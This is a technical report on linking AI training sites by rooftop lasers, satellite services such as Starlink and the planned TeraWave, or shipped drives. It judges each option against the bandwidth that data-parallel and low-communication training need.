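Commercial links are about a hundred times slower than NICT's. The best-known supplier is Taara, which came out of X, the research lab of Google's parent company. Its Lightbridge terminals carry 20 Gbps up to 20 km. In November 2026, Taara was demonstrating them over 14 km in Texas with AT&T and Nokia (Salivio, 2026, *Taara eyes US enterprise & federal market after AT&T test*).

Taara's newer product, Beam, carries 25 Gbps as far as 10 km. It is the size of a shoebox and steers light electronically with more than a thousand tiny emitters, so it needs no moving mirrors. Computer Weekly's *Taara unveils photonics platform for wireless comms* lists clusters of datacenters among Beam's intended uses. When Beam launched in early 2026, customers could only request early access.

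Taara markets its links to datacenter operators. In Fierce Network's *Taara pitches wireless optical links as a fast fiber fix*, Taara's chief executive, Mahesh Krishnaswamy, argues that expensive chips sit idle while operators wait for fiber. A laser link could connect the chips in the meantime and later serve as a backup. Taara has reached 160 Gbps in a test by placing several terminals side by side. Krishnaswamy concedes that the largest operators want 800 Gbps to 1.6 Tbps, so the company is starting with smaller ones that need about 100 Gbps. At the time of the interview, Taara had not begun pilots with any of them.

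A rival, X-lumin, has reported 400 Gbps and also mentions links between datacenters, but Converge Digest notes that the company's announcement gave no details of distance or weather.

Companies' reliability figures may not show how a laser link performs on its own in all weather. Optics & Photonics News' *Taara Spins Out of Alphabet's X to Expand FSO Communications* gives an availability above 99.9% in conditions that include haze and light rain, but it does not mention fog. Taara advertises 99.999% for a later model, Lightbridge Pro, but that figure includes a radio or fiber backup, which automatically takes over the traffic in bad weather. The laser alone would have lower availability. In IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Taara Lightbridge Pro*, the editor expects network operators to ask for several years of availability data for each climate region.

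Independent data of that kind are scarce. The two Eindhoven tests covered 25 days in one city, in late summer and autumn. A developer could estimate availability elsewhere from airport visibility records, as ITU suggests, but fog is often local, so those records may not represent conditions in the nearby city.

### Between sites in one metropolitan area

A 20 Gbps link between two sites 10 km apart with a clear line of sight would average about 18 Gbps if it worked 92% of the time, as in Eindhoven's foggy week. That is well above the 0.2 and 4 Gbps reference rates and just above the 17 Gbps rate. A second pair of terminals would provide a comfortable margin. The beams would be about a meter wide at the far end, so the two links could sit a few meters apart without interfering.

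The 1.6 Tbps needed for ordinary data parallelism would take 80 such links. A developer could instead attach coherent transceivers to better terminals, and the experiments in Tokyo and Eindhoven suggest that one or two pairs would be enough in clear weather. Krishnaswamy says Taara plans to reach terabit speeds, but the company doesn't yet sell a product that does. Extra links would not help in fog, which blocks them all at once, and data parallelism stops whenever the sites cannot exchange gradients.

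Low-communication training tolerates outages much better, because sites can keep training through them. The reference model would take 2,160 inner steps during six hours of fog, slightly more than the longest interval in the DiLoCo tests. It would take 8,640 steps during a full day of fog, well beyond that interval. An occasional long gap is probably less harmful than long gaps throughout training, but the published tests did not cover occasional gaps.

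A cautious developer could avoid relying on that guess in two ways. One is to pause training until the fog clears. At 92% availability, a 116-day run would then take 126 days, which is inconvenient but not prohibitive.

The other option is to add a microwave link. An ordinary 1.2 Gbps radio could send the 500-gigabyte payload in 56 minutes, the time taken by 333 inner steps. Fog would then only lengthen the synchronization interval from 100 steps to 333, which is within the range that small models tolerated well. Van Vliet and colleagues also recommend radio as a fallback, because no single laser link can get through thick fog. The combination is weakest in very heavy rain, which affects both lasers and high-frequency radio, but low-band microwave would lose little signal over 10 km.

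### A 500 km chain

With 20 km hops, a 500 km route needs 25 hops and 26 towers or tall buildings. As in a radio chain, one blocked hop stops the whole chain, so small differences in local weather have a large effect. The figures in the table hold if hops fail independently. The last column is for a chain with a 1.2 Gbps microwave link added to every hop, where the whole chain slows to that speed whenever any laser fails.

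| Laser availability per hop | All 25 lasers working | Average speed, lasers only | Average speed with radio backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 12% | 2.5 Gbps | 3.5 Gbps |
| 99% | 78% | 16 Gbps | 16 Gbps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 20 Gbps | 20 Gbps |

The 92% comes from a single foggy week over 4.6 km. The year-round average for a hop of that length would probably be higher, but a 20 km hop is more vulnerable. Assuming independent failures is also somewhat too pessimistic, as it is for rain on a radio chain. A chain might therefore work well in a dry region, but it would not in one with frequent fog.

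In a dry region, one laser per hop would comfortably meet the 4 Gbps rate, and two would meet the 17 Gbps rate. In a damp region, the averages are misleading because a chain that works 12% of the time would leave the sites unconnected for long periods, and adding lasers would not shorten them. With a radio on every hop, the sites could still exchange updates about once an hour. But the radios would carry the traffic most of the time, so the developer could save money by leaving out the lasers.

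The developer could also put a few drives in each tower to store data along the way, so that an update could move forward whenever the next hop was clear. The hops would no longer all have to work at the same time, and average capacity would return to about 18 Gbps even at 92% availability. But updates would be delayed. If each foggy spell lasted six hours, an update would wait an average of three hours at a blocked hop. With 8% of hops blocked at any time, the total wait over 25 hops would average about six hours. Training would then have to merge updates more than 2,000 steps old, whereas the delay in the overlap experiments was at most a few hundred steps.

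Sending 1.6 Tbps over 500 km remains out of reach in practice. NICT's terminals have a range of 7.4 km, so a chain of them would need 68 hops. Even if each hop were available 99% of the time, the whole chain would work only half the time, and ordinary data parallelism would stop for the other half.

### Aircraft and balloons

Relays in the stratosphere would replace most of these towers. At an altitude of 20 km, two uncrewed aircraft or balloons can have a line of sight at up to about 1,000 km apart. With one above each site, a 500 km route would need only three hops: up, across and down. The long middle hop would be above nearly all clouds and fog.

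The hops to and from the ground are the weak points. Fog layers are often thin, so a beam going straight up crosses much less fog than a beam along the ground. Clouds are a bigger problem. Horst and colleagues estimate that a laser satellite network needs about ten ground stations to reach 99.9% availability, spread out so that at least one usually has a clear sky. A training site with one terminal has to wait for a gap in the clouds. Radio could replace the laser on the vertical hops, but its capacity would then limit the whole route.

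Laser hardware is getting close to practical for high-altitude platforms. According to NICT, these platforms can typically carry 5–25 kg and supply 50–200 watts, which roughly suits its two terminals. The institute planned to test the terminals on moving platforms in 2026 and to try a link of up to 10 Gbps between a satellite and a high-altitude platform in 2027. Lasers can already be aimed from a moving aircraft over far greater distances. In February 2026, the European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) announced a laser link between an aircraft and a geostationary satellite more than 36,000 km away.

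Keeping platforms in position for a training run of several months is a further difficulty. Taara's technology began in Loon, Google's project to provide internet access from balloons, which Google wound down in 2021. A developer would need spare aircraft or balloons to replace those that drifted away or needed maintenance. Rooftop terminals can connect sites in the same city without aircraft or balloons. Airborne relays are more useful over hundreds of kilometers, where a ground chain would need dozens of towers in clear weather.

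## Satellite links

A satellite link needs a clear view of the sky at each end but no towers between the sites. With services on sale in 2026, two sites could probably exchange updates at 0.2 or 4 Gbps anywhere in an operator's coverage area. Reaching 17 Gbps would require a special arrangement with an operator. No satellite network in orbit can carry 1.6 Tbps between two sites, but Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, has announced one that would.

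### The parts of a satellite path

An antenna at the site, called the user terminal, sends data to a satellite by radio. The satellite usually sends it down to a gateway, a large ground station with a fiber connection to the internet. Newer satellites can also pass data to one another by laser and send it down somewhere else. For two training sites on the same satellite network, the most direct path runs from terminal to satellite to terminal, without a gateway or fiber. Consumer services normally send traffic through a gateway even if both ends are customers, so part of their path is ordinary internet fiber.

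Antenna size and transmitter power limit a terminal's data rate. The link to the satellite also depends on spectrum, because a satellite covers the ground with many beams and all the customers in one beam share that beam's frequencies. Gateways also have to share limited spectrum, but they use bigger dishes and often different bands.

Lasers between satellites don't pass through air, so weather cannot interrupt them. SpaceX says each laser on its Starlink satellites can carry up to 200 Gbps, far more than low-communication training needs. In early 2024, a SpaceX engineer reported that all of Starlink's lasers together carried 42 petabytes a day, an average of 3.9 Tbps. Two sites using ordinary data parallelism and exchanging gradients at 1.6 Tbps in each direction would have used most of that.

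### Why total capacity says little

Starlink had more than 9,700 satellites in orbit in March 2026, according to SpaceNews' *Blue Origins surprise TeraWave constellation jolts LEO broadband race*. If each could send 100 Gbps to the ground, roughly the capacity SpaceX gives for its V2 Mini model, together they could send nearly 1 Pbps, a sixth of the capacity in Epoch AI's fiber design.

Two fixed sites can use very little of a satellite constellation's capacity. A satellite at 550 km has to be within about 940 km of a site to appear at least 25 degrees above the horizon. A circle of that radius covers 0.54% of the Earth's surface, so if the satellites were evenly spread, about 50 of them would be usable at any moment. The number is higher at middle latitudes, where the orbits crowd together, but those satellites also serve everyone else in the region. The rest are out of range, often over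 oceans. Alizée Acket-Goemaere of McKinsey told the trade magazine Via Satellite (2026) that operators deliberately build more capacity than they can sell, because satellites spend much of each orbit over places with little demand.

The satellites overhead cannot devote all their capacity to one spot. Starlink's customer terminals transmit in a band 0.5 GHz wide, from 14.0 to 14.5 GHz. At 3 bits per second per hertz, all the terminals in a beam can together send about 1.5 Gbps to a satellite on one polarization. Installing more terminals gives a site a larger share of that 1.5 Gbps but doesn't raise the total. To send more than that, the site has to use both polarizations, reach several satellites in different parts of the sky at once, or move to a wider band.

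### Why upload is the bottleneck

Most satellite customers download far more than they upload, and operators design their networks accordingly. Starlink sends data to customers over a band 2 GHz wide, four times as wide as the band customers use to send data back. The satellite also has a large antenna and plenty of power, while a cheap terminal transmits only a few watts.

According to figures SpaceX published in early 2025, its next satellite model, V3, is designed to send 1 Tbps to customers and receive 160 Gbps from them. The company described that 160 Gbps as 24 times the V2 Mini's figure, which implies that a V2 Mini can receive only about 7 Gbps from all the customers beneath it. Sending 1.6 Tbps from one site would therefore take the entire upload capacity of about 240 V2 Minis, several times as many as are usually in view. Ten V3 satellites would have enough total upload capacity,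 but the shared spectrum would still prevent one site from using it all.

In pretraining, each site sends as much as it receives, so the slower direction limits the speed. A terminal that downloads at 1 Gbps and uploads at 400 Mbps is in effect a 400 Mbps link. Reinforcement learning suits satellites better. With five such terminals, a site that only generates attempts could download a new version of the reference model every hour.

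### Services on sale

Ookla, which runs an internet speed test, measured a median upload of about 15 Mbps for American Starlink customers in early 2025. At that speed, a site would need 14 terminals to send 0.2 Gbps and about 270 to send 4 Gbps, which is probably more than the spectrum in one beam can support. Business plans give customers priority when the network is busy, but they use the same spectrum.

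Amazon promises downloads of 100 Mbps to 1 Gbps on its competing network, Amazon Leo, depending on the terminal, according to Space Intel Report. TechPlugged's *Blue Origin TeraWave satellite internet network takes aim at Starlink* gives an average of about 1 Gbps down and 400 Mbps up for existing LEO networks. Those figures are much too high for an average and match the maximum speeds Amazon advertises for its largest terminal, Leo Ultra. At its maximum speed, one Leo Ultra could carry more than the 0.2 Gbps rate, and ten could carry 4 Gbps if Amazon had enough spectrum and satellites overhead to serve them all at once.

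In March 2026, Amazon had 212 of its planned 3,232 satellites in orbit, according to SpaceNews. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites, had required Amazon to have half of them in orbit by July 30. *FCC gives Amazon Leo more time on satellite deployment* (Stan, 2026) reports that the FCC waived this deadline but took away the network's spectrum priority until March 2028. That could leave Amazon with less usable spectrum where its satellites and a rival's serve the same area. Production seems to be less of a problem than launches. SpaceNews reports that hundreds of finished satellites are waiting for rockets. *Amazon Hits 1,000 Sat Milestone; Blue Origin Bolsters Sat Manufacturing* (Jewett, 2026) reports that production reached 1,000 satellites in October.

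Large terminals are a better match for a training site. In 2023, SpaceX began to offer "community gateways", which bring a connection of up to 10 Gbps to a remote town or island, for local companies to distribute. It asked for $1.25 million up front and $75,000 a month for each gigabit per second. At those prices, connecting two sites at 4 Gbps for a four-month run would cost about $4.9 million:

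2 × ($1.25 million + 4 × 4 × $75,000) = $4.9 million

That is less than half the price of stringing 500 km of fiber on poles, and it stays the same if the sites are on different continents. But SpaceX has to agree to the deal, and an operator with a few gateways in a region can refuse a customer who wants to use all of one gateway's capacity around the clock.

The satellite company SES sells a similar service from medium orbit, called O3b mPOWER. Jean-Baptiste Thépaut, of the consultancy Novaspace, told Via Satellite that it is the usual choice for customers who need high capacity and can accept a large, expensive terminal. He put its limit at 10 Gbps per link. Even if that is the total for both directions, 5 Gbps each way would be enough for the 4 Gbps rate. Each site would need two to four links for 17 Gbps, and SES would have to reserve a large share of its regional capacity for one customer.

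SpaceX plans much faster service. In July 2026, it asked the FCC for permission to launch 100,000 third-generation satellites with "multi-gigabit" connections (Jewett, 2026, *SpaceX Files for 100,000-Satellite Gen-3 Constellation*). If uploads were also that fast, a handful of terminals could carry 4 Gbps.

### Lasers between the ground and orbit

Lasers would get around the shortage of spectrum, as they do between rooftops. The best-known test used TBIRD, a NASA satellite the size of a cereal box that orbited at about 530 km. In 2023, it sent data to a telescope in California at 200 Gbps and delivered 4.8 terabytes in one pass of about five minutes, equal to more than nine copies of the reference model at 4 bits per weight. In early 2025, the Chinese company Chang Guang Satellite reported a 100 Gbps laser link from orbit to a ground station on a truck.

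The average rate is far lower than the peak because a satellite in low orbit soon moves out of view. At TBIRD's altitude, a satellite that passes directly overhead stays more than 20 degrees above the horizon for about five minutes. If a site had four good passes a day and received 4.8 terabytes in each, it would average 1.8 Gbps, less than a hundredth of the peak. If clouds blocked half the passes, the average would fall to 0.9 Gbps.

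That would still be four times the lowest reference rate, so a single satellite could in principle collect updates from one site and deliver them to another. But a near-polar satellite's passes over a given site tend to come in two groups, roughly half a day apart. A ten-hour gap is 3,600 inner steps for the reference model, almost twice the longest interval in the DiLoCo tests. A continuous link needs enough satellites that another rises as each one sets, and a second telescope at the site to pick up the rising satellite.

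TBIRD's fast link also ran only from the satellite to the ground. Sending data up by laser is harder because turbulence is strongest near the ground. It bends an upward beam at the start of its path, so a small change in direction becomes a large miss by the time the light reaches the satellite. A downward beam meets the turbulence in its last few kilometers, so it has little distance left in which to drift off target.

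Clouds are the main weakness of any laser link to orbit. A communications company can work around them by spreading its ground stations over a wide area and connecting them with fiber, but a training site under a cap on fiber would have to reach such stations by radio.

Operators are beginning to test laser links in higher orbits. SpaceNews reports that SES and the startup K2 Space have built a test payload with laser equipment. The equipment is intended mainly for links between satellites and to a ground station from the French company Cailabs, but SES could also use it to test links to customers' terminals.

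### TeraWave

Blue Origin announced TeraWave in January 2026 as a network for companies, governments and datacenters. It would have 5,280 LEO satellites serving customers by radio at up to 144 Gbps each, and 128 MEO satellites offering up to 6 Tbps by laser. Both types of link would be as fast for uploads as for downloads, which is rare in satellite service. Blue Origin plans to sell direct connections between two points as well as internet access. According to SpaceNews, the company's FCC application mentions AI workloads and data transfer between datacenters. If TeraWave worked as described, it would be the closest of the substitutes to fiber.

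#### The 144 Gbps figure

The radio speed can be checked against the frequencies Blue Origin has requested. The FCC's *Applications Accepted for Filing* (2026) lists 37.5–42.0 GHz for sending data down, and 47.2–50.2 and 50.4–51.4 GHz for sending it up. Another Via Satellite (2026) article confirms that customers would use these bands, called Q and V, while gateways would use E-band. Customers would have 4 GHz for uploads, or 8 GHz counting both polarizations.

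A link has to carry 18 bits per second per hertz to send 144 Gbps through 8 GHz of bandwidth. Under Shannon's formula, this requires a signal at least 260,000 times as strong as the noise, or 54 dB above it. The fast E-band links that Analog Devices describes carry 6.3 bits per second per hertz over a few kilometers and need a signal 34 dB above the noise. A link to a satellite 530 km up would probably carry 4 or 5 bits per second per hertz, which is 32–40 Gbps over the same bandwidth.

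A site could still reach 144 Gbps by connecting to about four satellites at once, because narrow beams toward different parts of the sky can use the same frequencies. If 5,280 satellites were evenly spread, about 27 would be at least 25 degrees above the horizon. So 144 Gbps seems possible for a customer with several antennas and little competition nearby, but not over a single beam. One beam would be enough for 17 Gbps.

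Sources disagree about what the 144 Gbps figure means. Blue Origin presents it as the speed available to each customer, while *TerraWave enters the scene with lasers and game-changing data speeds* (Caton and Bergin, 2026) calls it the capacity of each satellite. If the paper is right, the LEO satellites together could carry 760 Tbps. Blue Origin plans to serve at most about 100,000 customers, so each would get 7.6 Gbps on average, and less in practice because satellites spend time over oceans. Its spokesperson Stephanie Plucinsky told SpaceNews that every customer would get reserved speeds. At that average, most customers' reserved speeds must be far below 144 Gbps.

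#### The 6 Tbps figure

Plucinsky told SpaceNews that each MEO satellite in the laser layer has a total capacity of 6 Tbps, which it can devote to a single connection between two ground terminals. The reference model's 1.6 Tbps would use about a quarter of that capacity. At the full 6 Tbps, a two-terabyte gradient would take 2.7 seconds to send, which would make each ten-second step about 27% longer if the sites paused training for each exchange.

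An anonymous satellite engineer told SpaceNews that the MEO satellites appear to send data back down instead of relaying it to others in the same layer. That would probably be adequate for training sites. A satellite at 8,000 km is at least 20 degrees above the horizon for every site within about 5,000 km of the point beneath it, so one satellite could link two sites up to 10,000 km apart. It would also stay in view for over an hour, compared with five minutes for TBIRD.

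The laser link would be much harder than TBIRD's because the satellites would orbit at 8,000 to 24,200 km. Caton and Bergin calculate that an aiming error of 0.1 degrees would move the beam 14 km off target from the lowest of these orbits. Even a perfectly aimed beam also spreads. With a spread of 0.01 milliradians, a tenth of the angle in the earlier rooftop example, it would be 80 meters wide after 8,000 km, and a telescope one meter across would catch one part in 6,400 of the light. From 24,200 km, the telescope would catch about one part in 59,000.

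No published test has come near 6 Tbps between the ground and orbit. TBIRD reached a thirtieth of that speed over at most a fifteenth of the distance Blue Origin plans. On the ground, the Eindhoven link reached 5.7 Tbps through city air, and Horst and colleagues sent almost 1 Tbps on one wavelength over 53 km in a test designed to imitate a satellite link. About seven such wavelengths would make 6 Tbps. The speed is therefore physically plausible, but Blue Origin would have to combine it with the range, the tracking and the upward beam in a product that customers can install.

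Thépaut told SpaceNews that one 6 Tbps link would exceed the total sellable capacity of most constellations outside geostationary orbit. He doubts that TeraWave will replace fiber for the largest datacenter operators, because they need very reliable connections and both of TeraWave's technologies are sensitive to weather.

#### Weather

The radio layer is supposed to take over when clouds block the lasers. Its signals pass through clouds but only partly through rain, although Caton and Bergin describe the links as weather-penetrating. Rain weakens Q- and V-band signals more than the lower-frequency signals of today's satellite networks. A signal from space passes through rain only in the lowest few kilometers of air, so it loses less strength than an E-band signal sent along a rainy route on the ground. Thépaut nevertheless regards rain as the main challenge and says Blue Origin has yet to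 show a convincing solution.

Weather outages matter less for low-communication training than they would for a bank or an army. If a storm cuts the radio link for an hour, the reference model runs 360 inner steps without an exchange, well within the range that small models tolerated.

#### Status in December 2026

Blue Origin applied for a license on January 21, 2026, and the FCC accepted the application for review on February 27, which means only that it appears complete enough to consider. There has been no public sign of a decision since. Logos Space Services, which plans 4,178 satellites in the same bands, waited 15 months for a license after first applying, according to SpaceNews. A similar wait would give Blue Origin a license around April 2027, before its planned first launches in the last quarter of that year.

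Rockets are a bigger worry. Blue Origin intends to use its own New Glenn, which had what the company called an anomaly on May 28, 2026, during a test firing of its engines with the rocket held on the ground. The company said that all its staff were accounted for. The official schedule does not seem to have changed, since EconoTimes' *SpaceX Seeks FCC Authority for Orbital Data Center* still gave the last quarter of 2027 in October. That month, SatNews' *Blue Origin Commits $550M to Texas Satellite Complex* (2026) reported that the company had committed $550 million to a satellite complex in Texas.

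New Glenn also has other customers. Novaspace counts 27 launches for Amazon Leo and five for the European operator Eutelsat. The analyst Roger Entner, quoted in Saha's *Blue Origin steps into the spotlight with a 6 Tbps space network*, estimates that TeraWave would need 257 launches. He assumed 21 satellites per launch, a figure from SpaceX's smaller Falcon 9. Blue Origin's *Application* (2026) for a separate constellation lists New Glenn's capacity as 70 metric tons, several times the Falcon 9's, so TeraWave could need far fewer launches, depending on how heavy its satellites are.

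Most analysts expect a long delay. Caleb Henry of Quilty Space told Via Satellite that he expects no significant launches before 2030, because TeraWave relies on so much new technology and broadband constellations usually take five to ten years to enter service. Manik Vinnakota of Telesat, a competitor building its own constellation, told SpaceNews that nobody yet makes customer terminals for these bands and that the terminals will probably need a lot of power.

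These doubts apply mostly to the LEO layer. The laser layer has only 128 satellites, so Blue Origin could launch it with a small fraction of the rockets, but its technology is the least proven.

#### Datacenters in orbit

In March 2026, Blue Origin applied for up to 51,600 satellites that would act as datacenters in orbit, communicating with one another by laser and with the ground through TeraWave and similar networks. Aviation Week's *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers* reports that SpaceX has permission for up to a million such satellites, with the first due by 2033. A site in orbit that trained a model together with one on the ground would face the same limits on ground links as two sites on Earth. Two sites in orbit could exchange updates without interference from weather.

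### Against the four reference rates

The table shows how many terminals or links each site would need if each terminal or link delivered its full upload speed. The counts exclude the effect of spectrum sharing, so the large numbers in the first two rows are not achievable in practice.

| Service | Upload speed | 0.2 Gbps | 4 Gbps | 17 Gbps | 1.6 Tbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink, typical customer in early 2025 | 15 Mbps | 14 | 267 | 1,134 | 107,000 |
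| Amazon Leo, largest terminal | 400 Mbps | 1 | 10 | 43 | 4,000 |
| Starlink community gateway or O3b mPOWER | up to 10 Gbps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 160 |
| TeraWave radio (planned) | up to 144 Gbps | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| TeraWave laser (planned) | up to 6 Tbps | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Existing satellite service can easily carry 0.2 Gbps. A rack of consumer terminals might be enough, and one large terminal certainly would be. The 4 Gbps rate is realistic with a large terminal at each site and an operator willing to sell the capacity. At 17 Gbps, the developer would need several large links per site and would become one of the operator's biggest customers in the region. With more than two sites, the sparse updates behind the 0.2 Gbps rate add to download traffic, which satellites handle better than uploads.

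If Blue Origin builds TeraWave as planned, its radio layer alone could easily carry 17 Gbps, and low-communication training would no longer need fiber at any distance. Twelve full-speed radio connections at one site would in theory total 1.6 Tbps, but they would need about 48 satellites in view at once, and only about 27 would be.

That leaves only the lasers for ordinary data parallelism, and clouds would delay training considerably. If the sky were clear 60% of the time at each site, independently, both would be clear only 36% of the time. Training that stops whenever the link does would then take 322 days instead of 116. A developer with access to TeraWave would do better to use low-communication training and send a 500-gigabyte payload, which takes less than a second at 6 Tbps and about half a minute at 144 Gbps.

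## Shipping drives between sites

A courier with a bag of solid-state drives can carry more data per day than any radio, laser or satellite link now on sale, but the data takes hours or days to arrive. Shipping drives is a good way to move datasets and finished models. It might also support low-communication training between sites about an hour apart by road. Between sites a day apart, the synchronization interval would be more than four times the longest in the DiLoCo tests.

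### The effective rate of a shipment

The effective rate of a shipment is the amount of data it carries divided by the door-to-door time, which includes writing the drives at one end and reading them at the other:

effective rate = data carried / (writing time + travel time + reading time)

A 100 TB shipment that takes 24 hours in total averages 9.3 Gbps, more than twice the 4 Gbps reference rate. Date (2016) warns in *Should You Upload or Ship Big Data to the Cloud?* that uploading large datasets can take unacceptably long even at 100 Mbps and above. At 100 Mbps, uploading 100 TB would take 93 days.

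The largest drive on sale in 2026 holds 245.76 TB. Micron's *Redefining rack-scale density with breakthrough energy efficiency versus hard drives* (2026) announced in May that the company had begun shipping it. One drive could hold more than 120 copies of the reference model's 16-bit weights (2 TB per copy), or 491 payloads of 500 GB.

These drives read much faster than they write. StorageReview's *Micron 6600 ION 245TB SSD Review* reports measured speeds of 2.84 gigabytes per second for writing and 12.7 for reading, so filling the drive takes 24 hours and emptying it takes more than five hours. The table uses those speeds and adds 24 hours of travel. If there are several drives, they share the data equally and all load at once.

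| Shipment | Writing | Reading | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 500 GB payload, one drive | 3 min | 39 s | 0.05 Gbps |
| 100 TB, one drive | 9.8 h | 2.2 h | 6.2 Gbps |
| 100 TB, 40 drives | 15 min | 3 min | 9.1 Gbps |
| One full drive (246 TB) | 24 h | 5.4 h | 10 Gbps |
| 40 full drives (9.8 PB) | 24 h | 5.4 h | 409 Gbps |

Dell sells a server that holds 40 of these drives and takes up two slots in a rack. Writing to all 40 at full speed would require the site's network to send the server data at about 900 Gbps.

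A developer could load data faster by using several smaller drives. According to StorageReview's *The Micron 6550 ION SSD*, a 61 TB model fills in 3.4 hours, so four of them would hold as much as the largest drive and load seven times faster. StorageReview's *DapuStor Shows a 512TB QLC SSD at FMS 2026* describes a drive with twice the capacity of the largest current one, but its maker has given no speed, price or release date.

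SSD prices have risen steeply. StorageReview's *Enterprise SSD Prices Run at 6.5x Last Year* puts a 30 TB drive of the cheaper flash type at $18,080 in the third quarter of 2026, up from $2,768 a year earlier. At that price per terabyte, a 245 TB drive would cost about $148,000. TechRadar's *World’s largest SSD has tripled in price in just nine months* found a 123 TB drive at $37,128, about half as much per terabyte. Evertiq's *NAND flash prices set to fall in 2027 as Chinese cloud firms* (2026) reports that TrendForce analysts expect contract prices to start falling in the first quarter of 2027. Drive prices matter little for shipping model updates, since a one-terabyte consumer drive can hold a whole payload.

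### Why the interval is the limit

Shipping drives would not work for the gradients of ordinary data parallelism, because each site needs the other's gradient before it can take the next step. A daily shipment would deliver 8,640 gradients at once, a day late. The load itself would be light enough for one person to carry. At 1.6 Tbps, a site produces about 17 petabytes a day, enough to fill 71 of the largest drives. Together they would weigh about 12 kg if each weighed as much as the 123 TB model, which has the same format.

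Low-communication training relaxes this constraint but does not remove it. With ten-second steps, exchanging once a day means taking 8,640 local steps between exchanges (H = 8,640), and a 100-day run has only about 100 exchanges. Each exchange uses a five-hundredth of the largest drive's capacity, so bigger drives would not help.

Sending couriers more often helps only partly. If a courier left every hour on a 24-hour trip, the sites could exchange updates every 360 steps, but each update would still arrive 8,640 steps late.

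The route also matters when there are more than two sites. If every site ships its update to a central site and waits for the merged model to come back, each round takes two trips. At a day per trip, H doubles to 17,280 and the run has 50 exchanges. The sites can avoid the second trip by shipping copies directly to one another and merging the updates themselves. Eight sites would then send 56 small packages per round.

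The table assumes that the sites keep training while the drives travel, and that each update leaves as the previous one arrives.

| Trip | Door to door | H | Exchanges in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour by road | 70 min | 420 | 2,057 |
| Five hours by road | 5 h 10 min | 1,860 | 465 |
| Overnight courier | 24 h | 8,640 | 100 |
| Overnight courier via a central site | 48 h | 17,280 | 50 |

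A developer whose training could tolerate one exchange a day would hardly need to ship drives. Sending 500 GB a day takes an average of 46 Mbps, which four ordinary Starlink terminals could upload, and the heaviest compression reduces that to 2.5 Mbps. Shipping drives for synchronization therefore has an advantage over a slow link only if the developer cannot use such a link or wants to avoid transmitting anything.

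### What the tests allow one to conclude

The longest interval in the DiLoCo tests was 2,000 steps, with a model of 150 million weights. Recent papers have mostly tested shorter intervals. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) tests intervals of 30 to 240 steps with eight workers and a model of 178 million weights. DiLoCo's loss rose from 2.950 to 3.008 over that range, and each doubling of the interval raised it by more than the one before (0.007, then 0.019, then 0.032).

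Going from 240 steps to 8,640 takes about five more doublings. If each doubling raised the loss as much as the last one did, the loss would rise by another 0.17. That would be serious, since quadrupling the model from 1 billion to 4 billion weights lowered the loss by only 0.24 in the Streaming DiLoCo tests. But the 0.17 figure is a crude extrapolation from a small model, and Charles and colleagues found that the penalty is smaller for larger models.

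Shipping drives looks more practical when judged by the number of exchanges training needs. In the main DiLoCo experiment, Douillard and colleagues synchronized only 128 times in 64,000 steps. *AutoLoCo* reports a 50,000-step run in which ordinary DiLoCo synchronized 100 times, which a daily courier could match in 100 days. The adaptive version synchronized 73 times and finished with a slightly lower training loss. About 100 exchanges can therefore be enough, at least for small models and when only about 500 steps separate them.

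Whether daily shipment would work depends partly on what determines how far the copies drift apart. If it is the share of the run between exchanges, a daily exchange in a 100-day run resembles H = 500 in those experiments. If it is the number of steps between exchanges, a daily exchange is far outside the tested range. No published experiment separates the two.

Updates sent by courier also arrive late. In the DiLoCo tests, the sites merged their updates as soon as an interval ended. Sites that use a courier must either wait, which would leave the chips idle for most of the run, or merge updates that are a full interval old. The eager method still worked with two workers when updates arrived 500 steps late, but a day's delay is 17 times as long. Lateness may also do more harm as the interval grows. In tests by Kopyshevskiy and colleagues with four workers, their overlapping method matched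 DiLoCo at H = 15, but its loss was 0.04 higher at H = 30 and 0.09 higher at H = 75.

So the evidence neither justifies relying on daily exchanges nor rules them out. A developer could test them without shipping anything, by splitting the chips in one datacenter into two groups and delaying the exchanges between them. The test would cost little compared with a frontier training run if it used a model with a few billion weights.

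The larger batches described earlier would also bring a daily exchange within the tested range of intervals.

### Two sites an hour apart

Short trips avoid most of these difficulties. Between two sites an hour apart by road, a trip takes 70 minutes, or 420 inner steps, and the effective rate is 0.95 Gbps. The total includes three minutes to write the payload, less than one to read it, and an allowance of six to carry the drive in and out. A 420-step delay is within both the 500-step interval at which small models did well and the longest delay in the eager tests.

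The developer would need two vehicles, one starting from each site. They would trade places every 70 minutes, each making about 20 trips a day. Running both for 100 days would cost $480,000, assuming $100 an hour for each vehicle and its driver. Fiber over 80 km would cost roughly $2–5 million at 2025 prices. But a two-hop microwave link could carry the same traffic for a few hundred thousand dollars, with a delay of minutes instead of an hour and no drivers to schedule.

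A half-hour traffic jam would add 180 steps to one interval, which is probably harmless if it happens only occasionally. Distance is a bigger constraint. On a five-hour drive, the interval of 1,860 steps would still be just within the range of the DiLoCo tests, but the delay before updates arrive would be almost four times the longest in any test of the eager method.

### Jobs that suit shipment

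Shipping drives works best when a site needs a lot of data once or only rarely. A one-day trip is faster than a 0.2 Gbps link for loads above about 2 TB. The threshold rises to about 43 TB at 4 Gbps and 184 TB at 17 Gbps.

Training data is the clearest case for shipping drives, because each site can receive its share before training starts, so a delay of a day or two does no harm. At four bytes per token, 20 trillion tokens take up 80 TB, a third of the largest drive's capacity. Sending them over a 0.2 Gbps link would take 37 days.

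Drives could also help a site recover after a long outage. The reference model's 6 TB training state, or checkpoint, would take about 2.8 days to send over a 0.2 Gbps link. An overnight courier would deliver it sooner, and the link could then carry the updates made in the meantime. Shipping a finished model is even easier because it is only 2 TB and nobody has to send anything back.

Shipping also suits models that developers train in parts and merge once, because each site receives the starting model once and sends back one trained part. *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes such a method for fine-tuning, the stage that teaches a trained model to follow instructions. The method divides the datasets into groups, trains a separate copy of the model on each group with no communication between copies, and then averages the copies once, giving more weight to those trained on more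 text. *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar step near the end of pretraining, in which each specialist model trained for only 500 steps before the merge.

Both methods start from a model that already works, and the specialists train too briefly to diverge much. Douillard and colleagues call a single exchange at the end sub-optimal for longer training.

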